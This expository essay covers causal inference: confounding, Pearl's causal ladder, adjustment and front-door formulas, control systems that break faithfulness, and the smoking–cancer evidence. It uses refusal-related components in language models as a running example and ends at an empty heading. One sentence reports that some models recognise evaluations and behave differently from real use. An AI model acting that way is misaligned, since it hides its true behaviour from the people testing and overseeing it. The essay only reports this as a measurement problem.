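# Observation, Intervention and Causal Explanation in Complex Systems and AI Models

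## What a causal claim says that an observed pattern does not

To learn why a complex system such as a brain, a cell, an economy or an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves as it does, researchers can watch it, or they can change something in it and see what happens. An observational study records a system without setting any of its variables. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine its value. Much of science relies on observation because it is often cheaper and sometimes the only ethical or practical option. How far observation can go towards explaining a system is an old question in statistics, medicine and biology. AI researchers now face it too, because they train their models on examples instead of writing the inner workings by hand.

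A researcher might record a chatbot's internal activity and find one component that tends to be active when the chatbot refuses a request and inactive when it complies. To say whether that component caused a particular refusal, the researcher needs some vocabulary for causes and some idea of what a component of a chatbot is.

### Inside a language model

A chatbot runs on a language model, which is a kind of neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the general design. Simple processing units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells, sit in layers and pass numbers along connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. Developers show the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. For a language model, this begins with pre-training on an enormous body of text, usually to predict what comes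 next. In post-training, developers train the model further on narrower sets of examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, often based on human ratings. The model learns to refuse harmful requests mostly during post-training.

In ordinary use, a network's weights stay fixed while its activations change with every prompt. An activation is the number a unit produces when the network processes an input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the computation as a chain in which the input is a⁽⁰⁾ = x, each layer computes a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) from the layer before it, and the last layer's activations are the output. A researcher who has the weights can therefore record every activation on any prompt, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Within one pass through the network, earlier layers affect later ones but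 not the reverse. But a language model produces its reply piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so activations halfway through a reply may be an effect of a refusal that has already begun.

According to the same report, companies also wrap models in other software, which may include a filter that blocks certain inputs or outputs. If a filter produced the chatbot's refusal, no component of the model did, even one whose activity closely matched the refusal.

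### Confounding, and a worked example

A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down does not cause one. Low atmospheric pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm. James Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses this example to distinguish a spurious connection from a causal one. Pressure is a confounder here, meaning a common cause that makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other.

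The component and the refusal could be related in the same way, with the harmfulness of the request in the role of the pressure. Findings from real models make this plausible. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined three open chat models and found that some activations group prompts mainly by whether they are harmful, while others group them mainly by whether the model refuses. These groupings differ because the models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports the same separation in a reasoning model, which generates intermediate steps before its answer. The evidence from the reasoning model is correlational, and one of the paper's interventional results on other models disappeared under a stricter control.

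In an invented example of confounding, a researcher runs 1,000 prompts through a model, half of them harmful. The component fires (its activation passes some threshold) on 80% of the harmful prompts and 20% of the harmless ones. The model refuses 90% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones, whether or not the component fires.

| | Component fires | Component silent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 400 prompts, 360 refusals | 100 prompts, 90 refusals |
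| Harmless prompts | 100 prompts, 10 refusals | 400 prompts, 40 refusals |
| All prompts | 500 prompts, 370 refusals (74%) | 500 prompts, 130 refusals (26%) |

The bottom row shows a gap of 48 percentage points in refusal rate between prompts that make the component fire and prompts that don't. This gap is useful for prediction. Guessing "refusal" whenever the component fires and "answer" whenever it doesn't gives the right result on 740 of 1,000 prompts. But there is no gap within either of the upper rows. The model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whether or not the component fires. The 48 points come entirely from the mix of prompts, because 400 of the 500 prompts that make the component fire are harmful, compared with 100 of the 500 that don't.

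The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation for this difference. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x occurred, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets x by intervention. If the researcher forces the component to fire on all 1,000 prompts, the model refuses 450 harmful and 50 harmless ones, or 50%. If the researcher forces it to stay silent, the model again refuses 50%. An intervention cuts the link from the confounder to the component, so any difference between these two rates would be the component's own effect on refusal.

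Sometimes the researcher can get the same answer without the experiment. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the formula for a case of exactly this shape, known as the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here y is refusal, x is the state of the component, and z ranges over the values of the confounder, harmful and harmless. The formula weights the refusal rate within each group of prompts by that group's share of all prompts, P(z). When the component fires, this gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The sum is the same when the component is silent, so the component's effect on refusal, which is the difference between the two, is zero. The observed refusal rate when the component fires instead weights each group by its share of the prompts on which the component fired, P(z | x), which gives 0.9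 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. P(z) is the right weight for an intervention because switching the component on by hand does not make more of the prompts harmful.

All of this depends on assumptions about what causes what. In Pearl's version, refusal must influence neither the component nor harmfulness, the component must not influence harmfulness, and nothing apart from harmfulness may affect both the component and refusal. Pearl adds that data on these three variables cannot test the assumptions. Suppose the 400 harmful prompts on which the component fires all present the request as fiction, while the other 100 ask outright. The component might then be the reason the model refuses the fictional requests, and the table would look exactly the same. Silencing the component would reveal the mistake, because the model would then answer most of those requests.

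Woodward's article counts a change to a variable as an intervention only if it meets four conditions. The change must take full control of the variable away from its usual causes, affect the outcome only through that variable, not stem from something that affects the outcome by another path, and leave the outcome's other causes alone. An experimenter who sets a barometer needle according to the atmospheric pressure breaks the third condition, because the pressure also affects the weather. Giving patients a pill breaks the second if they recover because they expect it to work. Editing one component of a network also breaks the second if the edit disturbs neighbouring components that affect the outcome.

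### The causal ladder

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which other writers call the causal ladder. The lowest is association, or seeing, such as whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The second is intervention, or doing, such as what would happen to sales if the shop doubled the price. Old sales figures do not settle that, even if they include a period of high prices, because the shop's reasons for raising prices then may also have affected sales. The highest level is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether my headache, which went away after I took an aspirin, would have gone away without it. Pearl writes these as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′.

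*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) applies the same scheme to machine learning. It places learning from a fixed dataset under association, and "bandit" algorithms, which learn by trying options and observing the rewards, under intervention.

Evidence from one level is not enough to answer questions at a higher one. Pearl states plainly that no amount of passive observation alone can establish the effect of an intervention. The adjustment formula worked only because the researcher supplied causal assumptions along with the data. There are separate theorems on which assumptions are enough and when they are believable.

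The step from intervention to counterfactual is easier to miss. The model gave 500 refusals with the component forced on and 500 with it forced off. This result is consistent with the component making no difference to any prompt. It is equally consistent with the component affecting 100 of the 500 harmful prompts: the model refuses 50 only if the component fires, 50 only if it is silent, and the other 400 either way. Either setting then produces 450 refusals among the harmful prompts, so the average effect is zero.

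A drug trial cannot show what would have happened to the same patients without the drug, because nobody can go back and withhold it. With a network, a researcher can run the same prompt twice, silencing the component the second time, and compare the outputs. Joshi and colleagues accept that such a result holds for that run, but not that it extends to other prompts without a model of how the parts fit together. They also call counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a single unit in a single run. The caution applies better to claims about a concept such as honesty, where it is unclear which numbers inside the network one would have to change.

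Their paper also uses refusal as its running example, and shows how limited the justified conclusions are. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then the intervention affects refusal on the prompts tested, but other mechanisms may also be involved. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on the internal workings of models and judged that about half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. They inferred a claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use more out of habit than to assert causation, so the figure reflects loose wording at least as much as wrong conclusions.

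### When the evidence gives only one answer

A causal quantity is identifiable when the available evidence and the stated assumptions narrow it down to one answer. In the example of the 1,000 prompts, the component's effect on refusal is not identifiable if the researcher never noted which prompts were harmful and assumes nothing about causes. The component fired on 500 prompts, and 370 of them ended in refusal. As far as the researcher knows, anywhere from none to all of the other 500 would have ended in refusal had it fired on them too, so the refusal rate with the component forced on lies between 37% and 87%. Of the 500 prompts on which it did not fire, 130 ended in refusal, so by the same reasoning the rate with the component forced off lies between 13% and 63%. The effect could therefore be anything from a 26-point decrease to a 74-point increase. Even a million prompts in the same proportions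 would not narrow this range.

If we also know which prompts are harmful, and assume there is no other confounder, the range of possible effects narrows to a single value, zero. An experiment that sets the component's value on every prompt gives the same result without that assumption.

Explanations, like numerical quantities, can fail to be identifiable. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them will not distinguish them, but testing them with a magnet will. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot distinguish an equivalence class. A researcher who has done only those tests can justify narrowing the explanation to that class, but not choosing one hypothesis within it.

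### Explaining as saying what would make a difference

Of the several accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science, the interventionist account, whose best-known defender is Woodward, fits this vocabulary most directly. In *Causal Explanation in Biology*, the philosopher Lauren Ross explains that, on this account, X causes Y if, in at least some background circumstances, an intervention on X alone would change Y or the probability of its various values. Ross compares causes to handles, though a cause need not be something anyone can actually manipulate. For example, the moon's position causes the tides because the tides would differ if the moon were elsewhere.

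On this account, explaining an outcome means saying what would have made a difference to it. A man who takes birth control pills does not become pregnant, but the pills do not explain this, since he would not have become pregnant without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, by Ross and Woodward, uses this old example to show how the account excludes irrelevant factors. A factor can predict an outcome without making a difference to it. Doctors can predict diabetes from haemoglobin A1c, a blood marker that does not cause the disease. The component in the worked example is a marker of this kind.

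Ross also asks for precision about what is being explained, especially the alternative it is contrasted with. "Why did the chatbot refuse?" might mean why it refused instead of answering, or why it refused this wording after answering another, and the causes may differ. A clear contrast also excludes conditions that are necessary but irrelevant. The chatbot could not have refused without electricity, but the power supply determines whether it replies at all, and the question was why it replied as it did.

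Some causes explain better than others. Ross prefers causes that control the outcome strongly, quickly enough to matter, and consistently across circumstances. Lack of vitamin C almost always causes scurvy, whatever the climate or a person's exercise habits, whereas a poor diet only sometimes leads to heart disease. A component that moved a model's refusal rate from 50% to 51%, and only for prompts in one phrasing, would be a cause of refusal but would explain it poorly. Intermediate steps also help, because each one is another place to intervene. In *Causation in neuroscience*, Ross and Bassett (2024) value causal information both for explaining how the brain works and for finding reliable targets for treatment.

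Some critics say this account is circular, since "intervention" is itself a causal notion. Woodward grants that the account cannot reduce causation to something simpler, but replies that one can often establish that a change to X was a proper intervention without already knowing whether X affects Y, which is why experiments can show whether it does. Others, who hold that to explain is to describe a mechanism, object that a drug trial can show that a drug works without showing how. The philosophers Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake object that the account will always favour the lowest-level, most detailed explanation, because more detail answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Neural networks give this objection some force, because the complete list of a model's weights allows a researcher to work out its output under any change, yet hardly anyone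 would accept the list as an explanation.

### Systems that adapt

Unlike barometers, many of the systems that scientists most want to explain change while someone studies them. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) describes complex adaptive systems as networks of causally related parts whose joint behaviour one cannot predict from the individual parts, and which reorganise themselves as their surroundings change. The paper's example is an ant colony, which builds an elaborate nest although no ant has a plan for it. More generally, an adaptive system changes its behaviour or structure in response to its circumstances, which can include damage and being studied.

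Such systems are full of feedback, in which a part affects others that in turn affect it. The adjustment formula in its simple form doesn't apply here, because it requires influence to run only from component to refusal. Feedback can also undermine interventions. *complex systems are hard to control*, an essay on steering deep learning systems, gives the example of a city that builds highways to relieve congestion. New road space tends to attract new drivers, so the effect of the road includes their response to it.

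Another difficulty is redundancy, where two or more parts of a system can each produce the same effect. Suppose two components of a model, A and B, can each trigger a refusal alone, and both fire on a harmful prompt. If a researcher silences only A, the model still refuses, so A appears to have no effect. A still counts as a cause under the interventionist definition, which requires only that changing A make a difference in some background circumstances. When B is already silent, silencing A does stop the refusal. But the researcher has to think of silencing B, and in a network with millions of units the list of candidates is long.

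Compensation looks similar from outside, but it happens after a part is removed or altered, when other parts change what they do and restore some of the lost function. *Systems Theoretic Techniques for Modeling, Control, and Decision Support* (2010) uses "robustness" for a system's capacity to keep functioning through disturbances. The more robust a system is, the more an experiment that removes one part will understate what that part did before.

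Dan Hendrycks (2024), in *complex systems*, puts AI systems in this class and warns that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects. How adaptive a language model is depends on the time span. During training, its weights change in response to examples. In use, the weights are fixed, but later layers still respond to changes an experimenter makes to earlier ones, so they may compensate within a single pass. According to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, some models can also distinguish an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. A researcher who records such a model only during tests may get an accurate record of behaviour that ordinary users never see.

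## When theory allows causes to be inferred from observation

Whether a record of a system can show why it behaves as it does is partly a mathematical question, and mathematicians have answered it for a broad class of systems. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns structural causal models, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Such a model lists a system's variables, gives each one a function that computes its value from other variables and from background factors outside the model, and assigns probabilities to those factors. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a fixed value. Anyone who had the complete model could therefore answer any question on the causal ladder.

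Researchers usually have data but no model. The theorem is that, for almost all models, complete knowledge at one level of the ladder leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions occur only in the step from intervention to counterfactuals. Observational data always leave some question about interventions open, because for every model there is another that produces exactly the same data but responds differently to some intervention.

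### Two models with the same data

One of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples uses two fair coins, tossed unseen for each patient at a clinic. In model A, the clinic treats the patient if coin 1 lands heads, and the patient recovers if coin 2 lands heads, so treatment has no effect. In model B, the clinic treats the patient if the two coins match. Patients recover with or without treatment if coin 1 lands heads. Treatment also cures patients for whom coin 1 lands tails and coin 2 lands heads.

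| Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Treated in model B? | Recovers in model B? | Would recover in model B if the clinic treated everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Tails | Yes | No | No |
| Tails | Heads | No | No | Yes |
| Heads | Tails | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heads | Heads | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In both models, patients are split equally among the four combinations of treated or untreated and recovered or not, so the clinic's records couldn't distinguish the models however many patients it saw. But if the clinic treated everyone, half would recover in model A and three quarters in model B. The benefit in model B doesn't show up in the records because the clinic never treats the patients whom treatment would help.

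Any data can be explained without assuming that one observed variable affects another. The data could come from a hidden die with one face for each combination of values, weighted by how often that combination occurs. If one roll sets every variable at once, the die reproduces the data. Every correlation can be explained this way, which is why researchers repeat the slogan "no causes in, no causes out".

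An effect inferred from observation can even have the wrong direction. In a medical example from the same paper, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. But if officials gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else, and doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only resistant people develop.

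Bareinboim and colleagues warn against taking their theorem as proof that causal inference is impossible in general, because it does not address what researchers can infer when they combine data with assumptions.

### What a known causal graph adds

The most common addition is knowledge of which variables affect which. Researchers draw this as a causal graph, with an arrow from A to B wherever A may directly affect B. The missing arrows are the stronger assumptions, because leaving an arrow out rules out a direct effect, while drawing one allows for an effect of any size.

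If the researcher has measured every confounder in the graph, the adjustment formula gives the effect on Y of intervening on X. More exactly, as Wu and Robeva (2026) state in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, the measured variables must block every back-door path from X to Y, and none of them may be an effect of X. A back-door path is a chain of arrows between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X, such as X ← Z → Y. Adjusting for an effect of X could remove part of the influence the researcher wants to measure.

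A researcher can sometimes work out a causal effect even when the confounder is hidden. Suppose patients decide for themselves whether to take a drug (X), which helps recovery (Y) only by lowering fever (Z). General health (U), which nobody recorded, influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. The graph is X → Z → Y, with arrows from U to X and from U to Y.

The derivation breaks the effect into two links and then joins them. General health does not affect fever except through the drug, so the link from drug to fever has no confounder, and observation gives it directly:

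P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x)

The link from fever to recovery does have a back-door path, Z ← X ← U → Y. The drug lies on that path, though, and the researcher knows who took it. Adjusting for the drug gives:

P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′)

Here x′ ranges over taking and not taking the drug. Since the drug reaches recovery only through fever, giving it to someone has the same effect on recovery as giving them the chances of fever that it produces. Joining the links gives the front-door formula:

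P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′)

Every term on the right comes from ordinary records and none includes U, but the formula still accounts for it. Among people who made the same choice about the drug, fever is independent of general health, so P(y | z, x′) equals Σ_u P(y | z, u) P(u | x′). Averaging over x′ gives Σ_u P(y | z, u) P(u), the recovery rate at fever level z for the population's natural mix of healthy and unhealthy people.

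In an invented example, half the patients take the drug, and fever falls in 80% of them and in 20% of the others. Among those who take it, 70% recover if their fever falls and 50% if it doesn't. Among those who don't, the figures are 40% and 20%. In the records, 66% of drug-takers recover, against 24% of the rest, a gap of 42 points. The average of the two groups' recovery rates is 55% when fever falls and 35% when it doesn't. Giving everyone the drug would therefore lead to 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 51% recovering, and giving it to no one would lead to 39%. The drug's effect is 12 points, and the other 30 arise because healthier people are more likely to take it.

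This relies heavily on the graph. If the drug also helped in some way that bypassed fever, or if healthier people's fevers fell more readily whatever they took, the answer could be wrong. Wu and Robeva proved that the formula holds only if Z intercepts every route from X to Y. They also showed that the other standard requirements, which concern back-door paths around Z, are stricter than necessary, and gave weaker conditions under which the formula still holds. Researchers seldom know the whole graph, but when they do, they can use the rules of Pearl's do-calculus to find a formula whenever one exists.

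### When nobody knows the graph

Causal discovery is the attempt to work out the causal graph from data. Many of its methods assume the Markov and faithfulness conditions, which *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2013) sums up in two slogans. The Markov condition, "no correlation without causation", requires the graph to account for every statistical dependence among the variables. The faithfulness condition, "no causation without correlation", requires variables joined by causal links to be statistically dependent.

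Even with both assumptions, a method that uses only independence relations between variables cannot distinguish many graphs. For example, in the chain X → Z → Y, X and Y are dependent, but they become independent once Z is known, because X gives information about Y only through Z. The same is true of the reversed chain, X ← Z ← Y, and of a common cause, X ← Z → Y.

The two chains still differ under intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues compare them using variables that are either 0 or 1, where each variable copies the one before it with some chance of error. If that chance is 10% at each step, both chains yield identical observational data. Setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 in 82% of cases if the chain runs from X to Y, but leaves that share at 50% if the chain runs from Y to X.

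A common effect, X → Z ← Y, produces a different pattern, in which X and Y are independent until Z is known and then become dependent. For example, a car may fail to start because the battery is flat or the tank is empty. The two faults may be unrelated across all cars, but among cars that won't start, those with a good battery are more likely to have an empty tank. Discovery algorithms search for this pattern to determine the direction of some arrows, and leave the others undirected.

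Background knowledge can help researchers infer causes from observation. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) describes a simple method that uses three variables, C, X and Y, where X is already known not to cause C. For example, C might be a person's age and X their blood pressure. If C and X are dependent, X and Y are dependent, and C and Y are independent once X is known, then X causes Y and no hidden confounder links them. If Y caused X, or a hidden factor caused both, X would be a common effect, and knowing X would make C and Y dependent. Under the stated assumptions, observation can therefore establish a cause even when hidden confounders are possible.

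Assumptions about the form of a relationship can also show which variable is the cause. Suppose X is 0 or 10, depending on a coin toss, and Y equals X plus some noise, which is 0 or 1 depending on another toss. Y is then 0, 1, 10 or 11. If Y caused X in the same way, X would be a straight-line function of Y plus noise independent of Y. Each value of Y goes with exactly one value of X, so that noise would have to be constant, and X would have to lie exactly on a line in Y. It doesn't, because X is 0 when Y is 0 or 1 and 10 when Y is 10 or 11, so only the model in which X causes Y fits.

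This method fails when everything follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, because a straight line with Gaussian noise fits equally well in both directions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) cites the general result that observational data are enough to learn every model with linear relationships, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden confounders. It adds that if hidden confounders are possible, observation alone can never determine any model.

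*CIDER-FM* (2026), a paper on AI models trained to predict the effects of interventions, gives a Gaussian example in which two causal models of the same four variables have identical observational distributions. The two causal models imply different effects for a treatment because an arrow's direction is unknown. More observational data cannot distinguish them, but a randomised experiment on one of the other variables can, without any intervention on the treatment itself.

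Ibeling and Icard proved that assumptions strong enough to allow causal inference in general cannot be verified statistically. Data may still contradict an assumption, as when a straight line fits in neither direction, but support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as physics, the order of events or earlier experiments.

### Control systems and the faithfulness condition

The faithfulness condition is known to fail when one variable affects another in two ways that cancel out. Exercise burns calories, but it also makes people hungry, and if they eat exactly enough to compensate, exercise and net calories will be uncorrelated although one affects the other. The standard defence is that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the two effects are drawn from any smooth distribution.

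Kennaway argues that this defence fails for a large and common class of systems: control systems, which use a source of energy to hold some variable near a target value despite outside disturbances. Examples include thermostats, cruise control and the processes that keep a mammal's body temperature steady. The normal operation of these systems breaks the link between cause and correlation, so no coincidence is needed.

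A thermostat set to 20 °C shows how theory can let us infer causes from observation. In a simple model, the room's temperature equals the outside temperature plus the number of degrees the heating adds. The thermostat raises the heating while the room is below 20 °C and lowers it while the room is above, until the room returns to 20 °C. It doesn't measure the outside temperature.

| Outside temperature | Degrees added by heating | Room temperature |
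|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 15 | 20 °C |
| 10 °C | 10 | 20 °C |
| 15 °C | 5 | 20 °C |

The room's temperature has exactly two causes, the weather and the heating, but its covariance with each is zero because it never changes. The weather and the heating are perfectly negatively correlated, although the weather affects the heating only through the room's temperature. Anyone who applied the faithfulness condition to these records would conclude that the heating does not affect the room's temperature. But if an intervention fixed the heating at 10 degrees, the room would be at 15, 20 or 25 °C depending on the weather.

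Real controllers are imperfect, as was the one Kennaway simulated. Its output changed at a rate proportional to the current error, while a disturbance drifted slowly and randomly. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the controlled variable had a correlation of 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance. In runs like these, correlations below about 0.05 are indistinguishable from zero. The disturbance and the output, which have no direct link, had a correlation of −0.999. The pattern persists in longer runs and with different settings. By contrast, in a passive system such as a ball resting in a bowl, the ball shifts in proportion to the force pushing it, so force and position correlate as one would expect.

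The philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that the coincidence defence does not cover systems that keep a quantity steady, and expects such systems to be widespread. Blom and Mooij study a related behaviour called perfect adaptation, in which a variable responds briefly to a lasting change and then returns to its old value. They show that causal discovery algorithms can draw causal arrows in misleading directions when the data come from such a system after it has settled. They suggest that this may be why algorithms sometimes disagree with biologists' accepted diagrams of how proteins signal to one another, though this hypothesis concerns one kind of data and other explanations are possible.

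### Can the missing causes be recovered?

Even if no real controller is perfect, so that some trace of the causes must remain, that trace can mislead. Suppose the thermostat offsets only nine tenths of any change in the weather. At outside temperatures of 5, 10 and 15 °C, the heating adds 14.5, 10 and 5.5 degrees, and the room is at 19.5, 20 and 20.5 °C. The room is warmest when the heating is lowest, as if heating cooled the room. Adjusting for the weather would normally correct this, but here the heating changes only when the weather does, so no two days have the same weather and different heating to compare.

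If something else also disturbed the heating, such as an unreliable gas supply, adjustment would become possible but would need very good measurements. Kennaway simulated an observer who could measure disturbances accounting for 90% of the variation. The output plus all the disturbances exactly equals the controlled variable, but with the unmeasured 10% left out, the correlation between this sum and the controlled variable fell to 0.13, because the missing disturbances, though small, varied about seven times as much as the tightly controlled variable. This problem gets worse as control improves.

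Time-series data are more promising. Someone who takes readings every minute may see a cold front arrive, the room cool slightly, the heating rise and the room warm up again. Weinberger develops this reply using the Watt governor, which steadies the speed of a steam engine. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms, which swing outwards as it speeds up and partly close the steam valve. Over short periods, the engine's speed determines the angle of the arms. Once everything has settled, the workload determines how much steam the engine needs, and so the angle of the arms, which determines the speed, so the causal arrow between angle and speed reverses. Weinberger argues that causal models can handle this reversal as long as each is used at its own time scale. A brief change in the workload affects the engine's speed for a moment but doesn't cause its long-run speed, while a lasting change does.

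This seems right about which causal claims are true. It helps less when the observer doesn't know that a controller is present or how quickly it acts. Kennaway illustrates this with a capacitor, an electrical component in which the current is proportional to the voltage's rate of change. Over a long period, the correlation between any bounded, smoothly varying quantity and its rate of change is zero. If the voltage wanders at random and the observer takes readings too far apart, the voltage and the current look unrelated by any statistical measure, even though the voltage's rate of change determines the current exactly. The connection shows up only when the readings are close enough together to follow the curve.

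The sources also disagree somewhat about whether a researcher could at least tell from the data that something is wrong. Weinberger cites an earlier thermostat model by Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes, which produces dependences that no causal graph can match under the faithfulness condition, so a careful researcher could notice the failure. Kennaway finds that the data from the simulated controllers do match some causal graph, but never the true one. The results probably differ because Zhang and Spirtes track the furnace and the temperature at successive moments, while Kennaway's correlations pool all the moments together.

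The most reliable reply is to disturb the system deliberately. The Test for the Controlled Variable, which Kennaway takes from William Powers, begins with a disturbance that ought to change some variable. If the variable barely moves, the lack of an effect is evidence of a causal connection, and the researcher looks for something else that changed to oppose the disturbance. For example, when someone opens a window on a cold day, the room stays near 20 °C while the heating burns more gas.

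Interventions on control systems can mislead too. A candle placed beside the thermostat will make the rest of the room cooler, and someone who hadn't found the thermostat might wrongly conclude that the furnace detects candles. Forcing the room to stay at 30 °C would shut the heating off and teach the researcher little about how it normally works. In any case, the test is an intervention, so its success is no defence of passive observation. An observer could do something similar only with enough background knowledge. For example, somebody who knows how cold an unheated house gets on a winter night can infer from a steady 20 °C that something is heating it.

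### How far equivalent models can disagree

The causal hierarchy theorem shows that models with the same observational data can disagree about interventions, but not by how much. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner with only observational data has a worst-case error of at least half the largest disagreement between models that fit the data. For example, if two models fit all the data but give different answers for 30% of the interventions in question, the learner will make the same predictions whichever model is true, so it must be wrong on at least 15% in one of the two cases. More data of the same kind cannot reduce this limit once every combination of circumstances that can occur has occurred.

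Their experiments show the problem in neural networks. Each image contained three handwritten digits, one of which was a pointer. A pointer from 0 to 4 selected the digit on the left, and a pointer from 5 to 9 selected the one on the right. The network had to say whether the selected digit was 5 or more. They also coloured the digits so that large ones were always reddish and small ones greenish. A network could therefore get every answer right from either the shapes or the colours.

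Networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers departed from the shape rule on 26% of edits, exactly as often as the colour rule does, because the networks had learned the colours. The researchers then gave one digit in ten a random colour during training, and with enough data the disagreement with the shape rule fell to 3%. The randomly coloured digits produced this improvement, and more images without them would not have helped. Real data usually contain some exceptions of this kind, so a perfect link between colour and size is an extreme case.

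Khanzadeh and colleagues also propose a way to settle such cases with few interventions. Their procedure keeps every candidate model that fits the data, finds the least demanding edit on which the candidates disagree, tries it on the real network and discards the candidates that predicted wrongly. It stops when no permitted edit can separate those that remain, and certifies that they all match the network closely on every permitted edit. Across 15 networks, this took an average of 13.6 edits per image. The researchers then tried every permitted edit and found that the certificates held for every image where the candidates included the network's true workings, which was 96% of images.

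For three further networks, none of the candidates was right. The researchers had built these networks to read the pointer through a separate pathway, so the unit that every candidate relied on for that job had no effect on the answer. When the procedure could also set that unit directly and make larger edits, 97% of runs ended with a false certificate. The procedure tests only where the candidates disagree, and they all agreed that the unit mattered. Adding twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the false certificates. Choosing every intervention at random exposed the faulty set of candidates in 97% of runs, although random selection required about eight times as much testing in the main comparison.

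## Observational studies of people, checked against experiments

The causal hierarchy theorem guarantees that observational data leave some question about interventions open, but it does not show how often real studies go wrong. In studies of people, researchers can sometimes check this directly by comparing an observational estimate with a randomised trial of the same question. Such a trial assigns treatment by chance, so no confounder can influence who gets it. Researchers in medicine and economics have been making these comparisons for decades.

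### Smoking and lung cancer

The best-known success of observational research, the finding that smoking causes lung cancer, was never fully checked by experiment because nobody could assign people to smoke for decades. In 1950, the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men in hospital with lung cancer with 649 male patients who had other diseases. Only 2 of the cancer patients were non-smokers, against 27 of the others. Patients' memories of their smoking might have been unreliable, so Doll and Hill also asked British doctors about their smoking in 1951 and then followed them. Over the first ten years, the annual death rate from lung cancer per 1,000 doctors was 0.07 among non-smokers, 0.57 among those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 among those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 among those who smoked more.

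The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that a person's genes might cause both the desire to smoke and the cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered in 1959 by working out how common such a hidden factor would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and the factor multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers have the factor, the smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is:

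R = (1 + p₁(k − 1)) / (1 + p₀(k − 1))

As k grows, R rises towards p₁/p₀ but never exceeds it. Smokers had about nine times the risk, so to explain this the factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 90% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers had it, it would also have to raise the risk almost 19-fold. If 90% and 20% had it, no increase in risk would be large enough. For the heaviest smokers, whose death rate was 32 times that of non-smokers, the factor would have to be at least 32 times as common. Geneticists later found variants associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer, but each copy raises the odds of the disease by only about 30%.

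The theorem still applies, because the argument relies on the judgement that no such factor is likely to exist. The argument also covers only confounding, not errors in choosing or measuring the subjects. Trials that randomly offered smokers help with quitting give a partial check. In the Lung Health Study, which followed 5,887 North American smokers with early lung disease for over 14 years, the group offered help had a death rate of 8.8 per 1,000 a year, compared with 10.4 in the other group. Only about a fifth of the group offered help quit for good, and the difference in lung cancer deaths alone was not statistically significant.

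In a 1965 lecture, Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal. They were strength, consistency across studies, specificity to one disease, whether the supposed cause comes first, whether more exposure goes with more disease, biological plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, evidence from experiments, and analogy with known causes. People often use the list as a checklist, although Hill denied that any item could settle the matter. Smoking fails on specificity, because it causes many diseases. Consistency means little if every study shares the same bias, and plausibility depends on what biologists believe at the time.

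### Hormone therapy and heart disease

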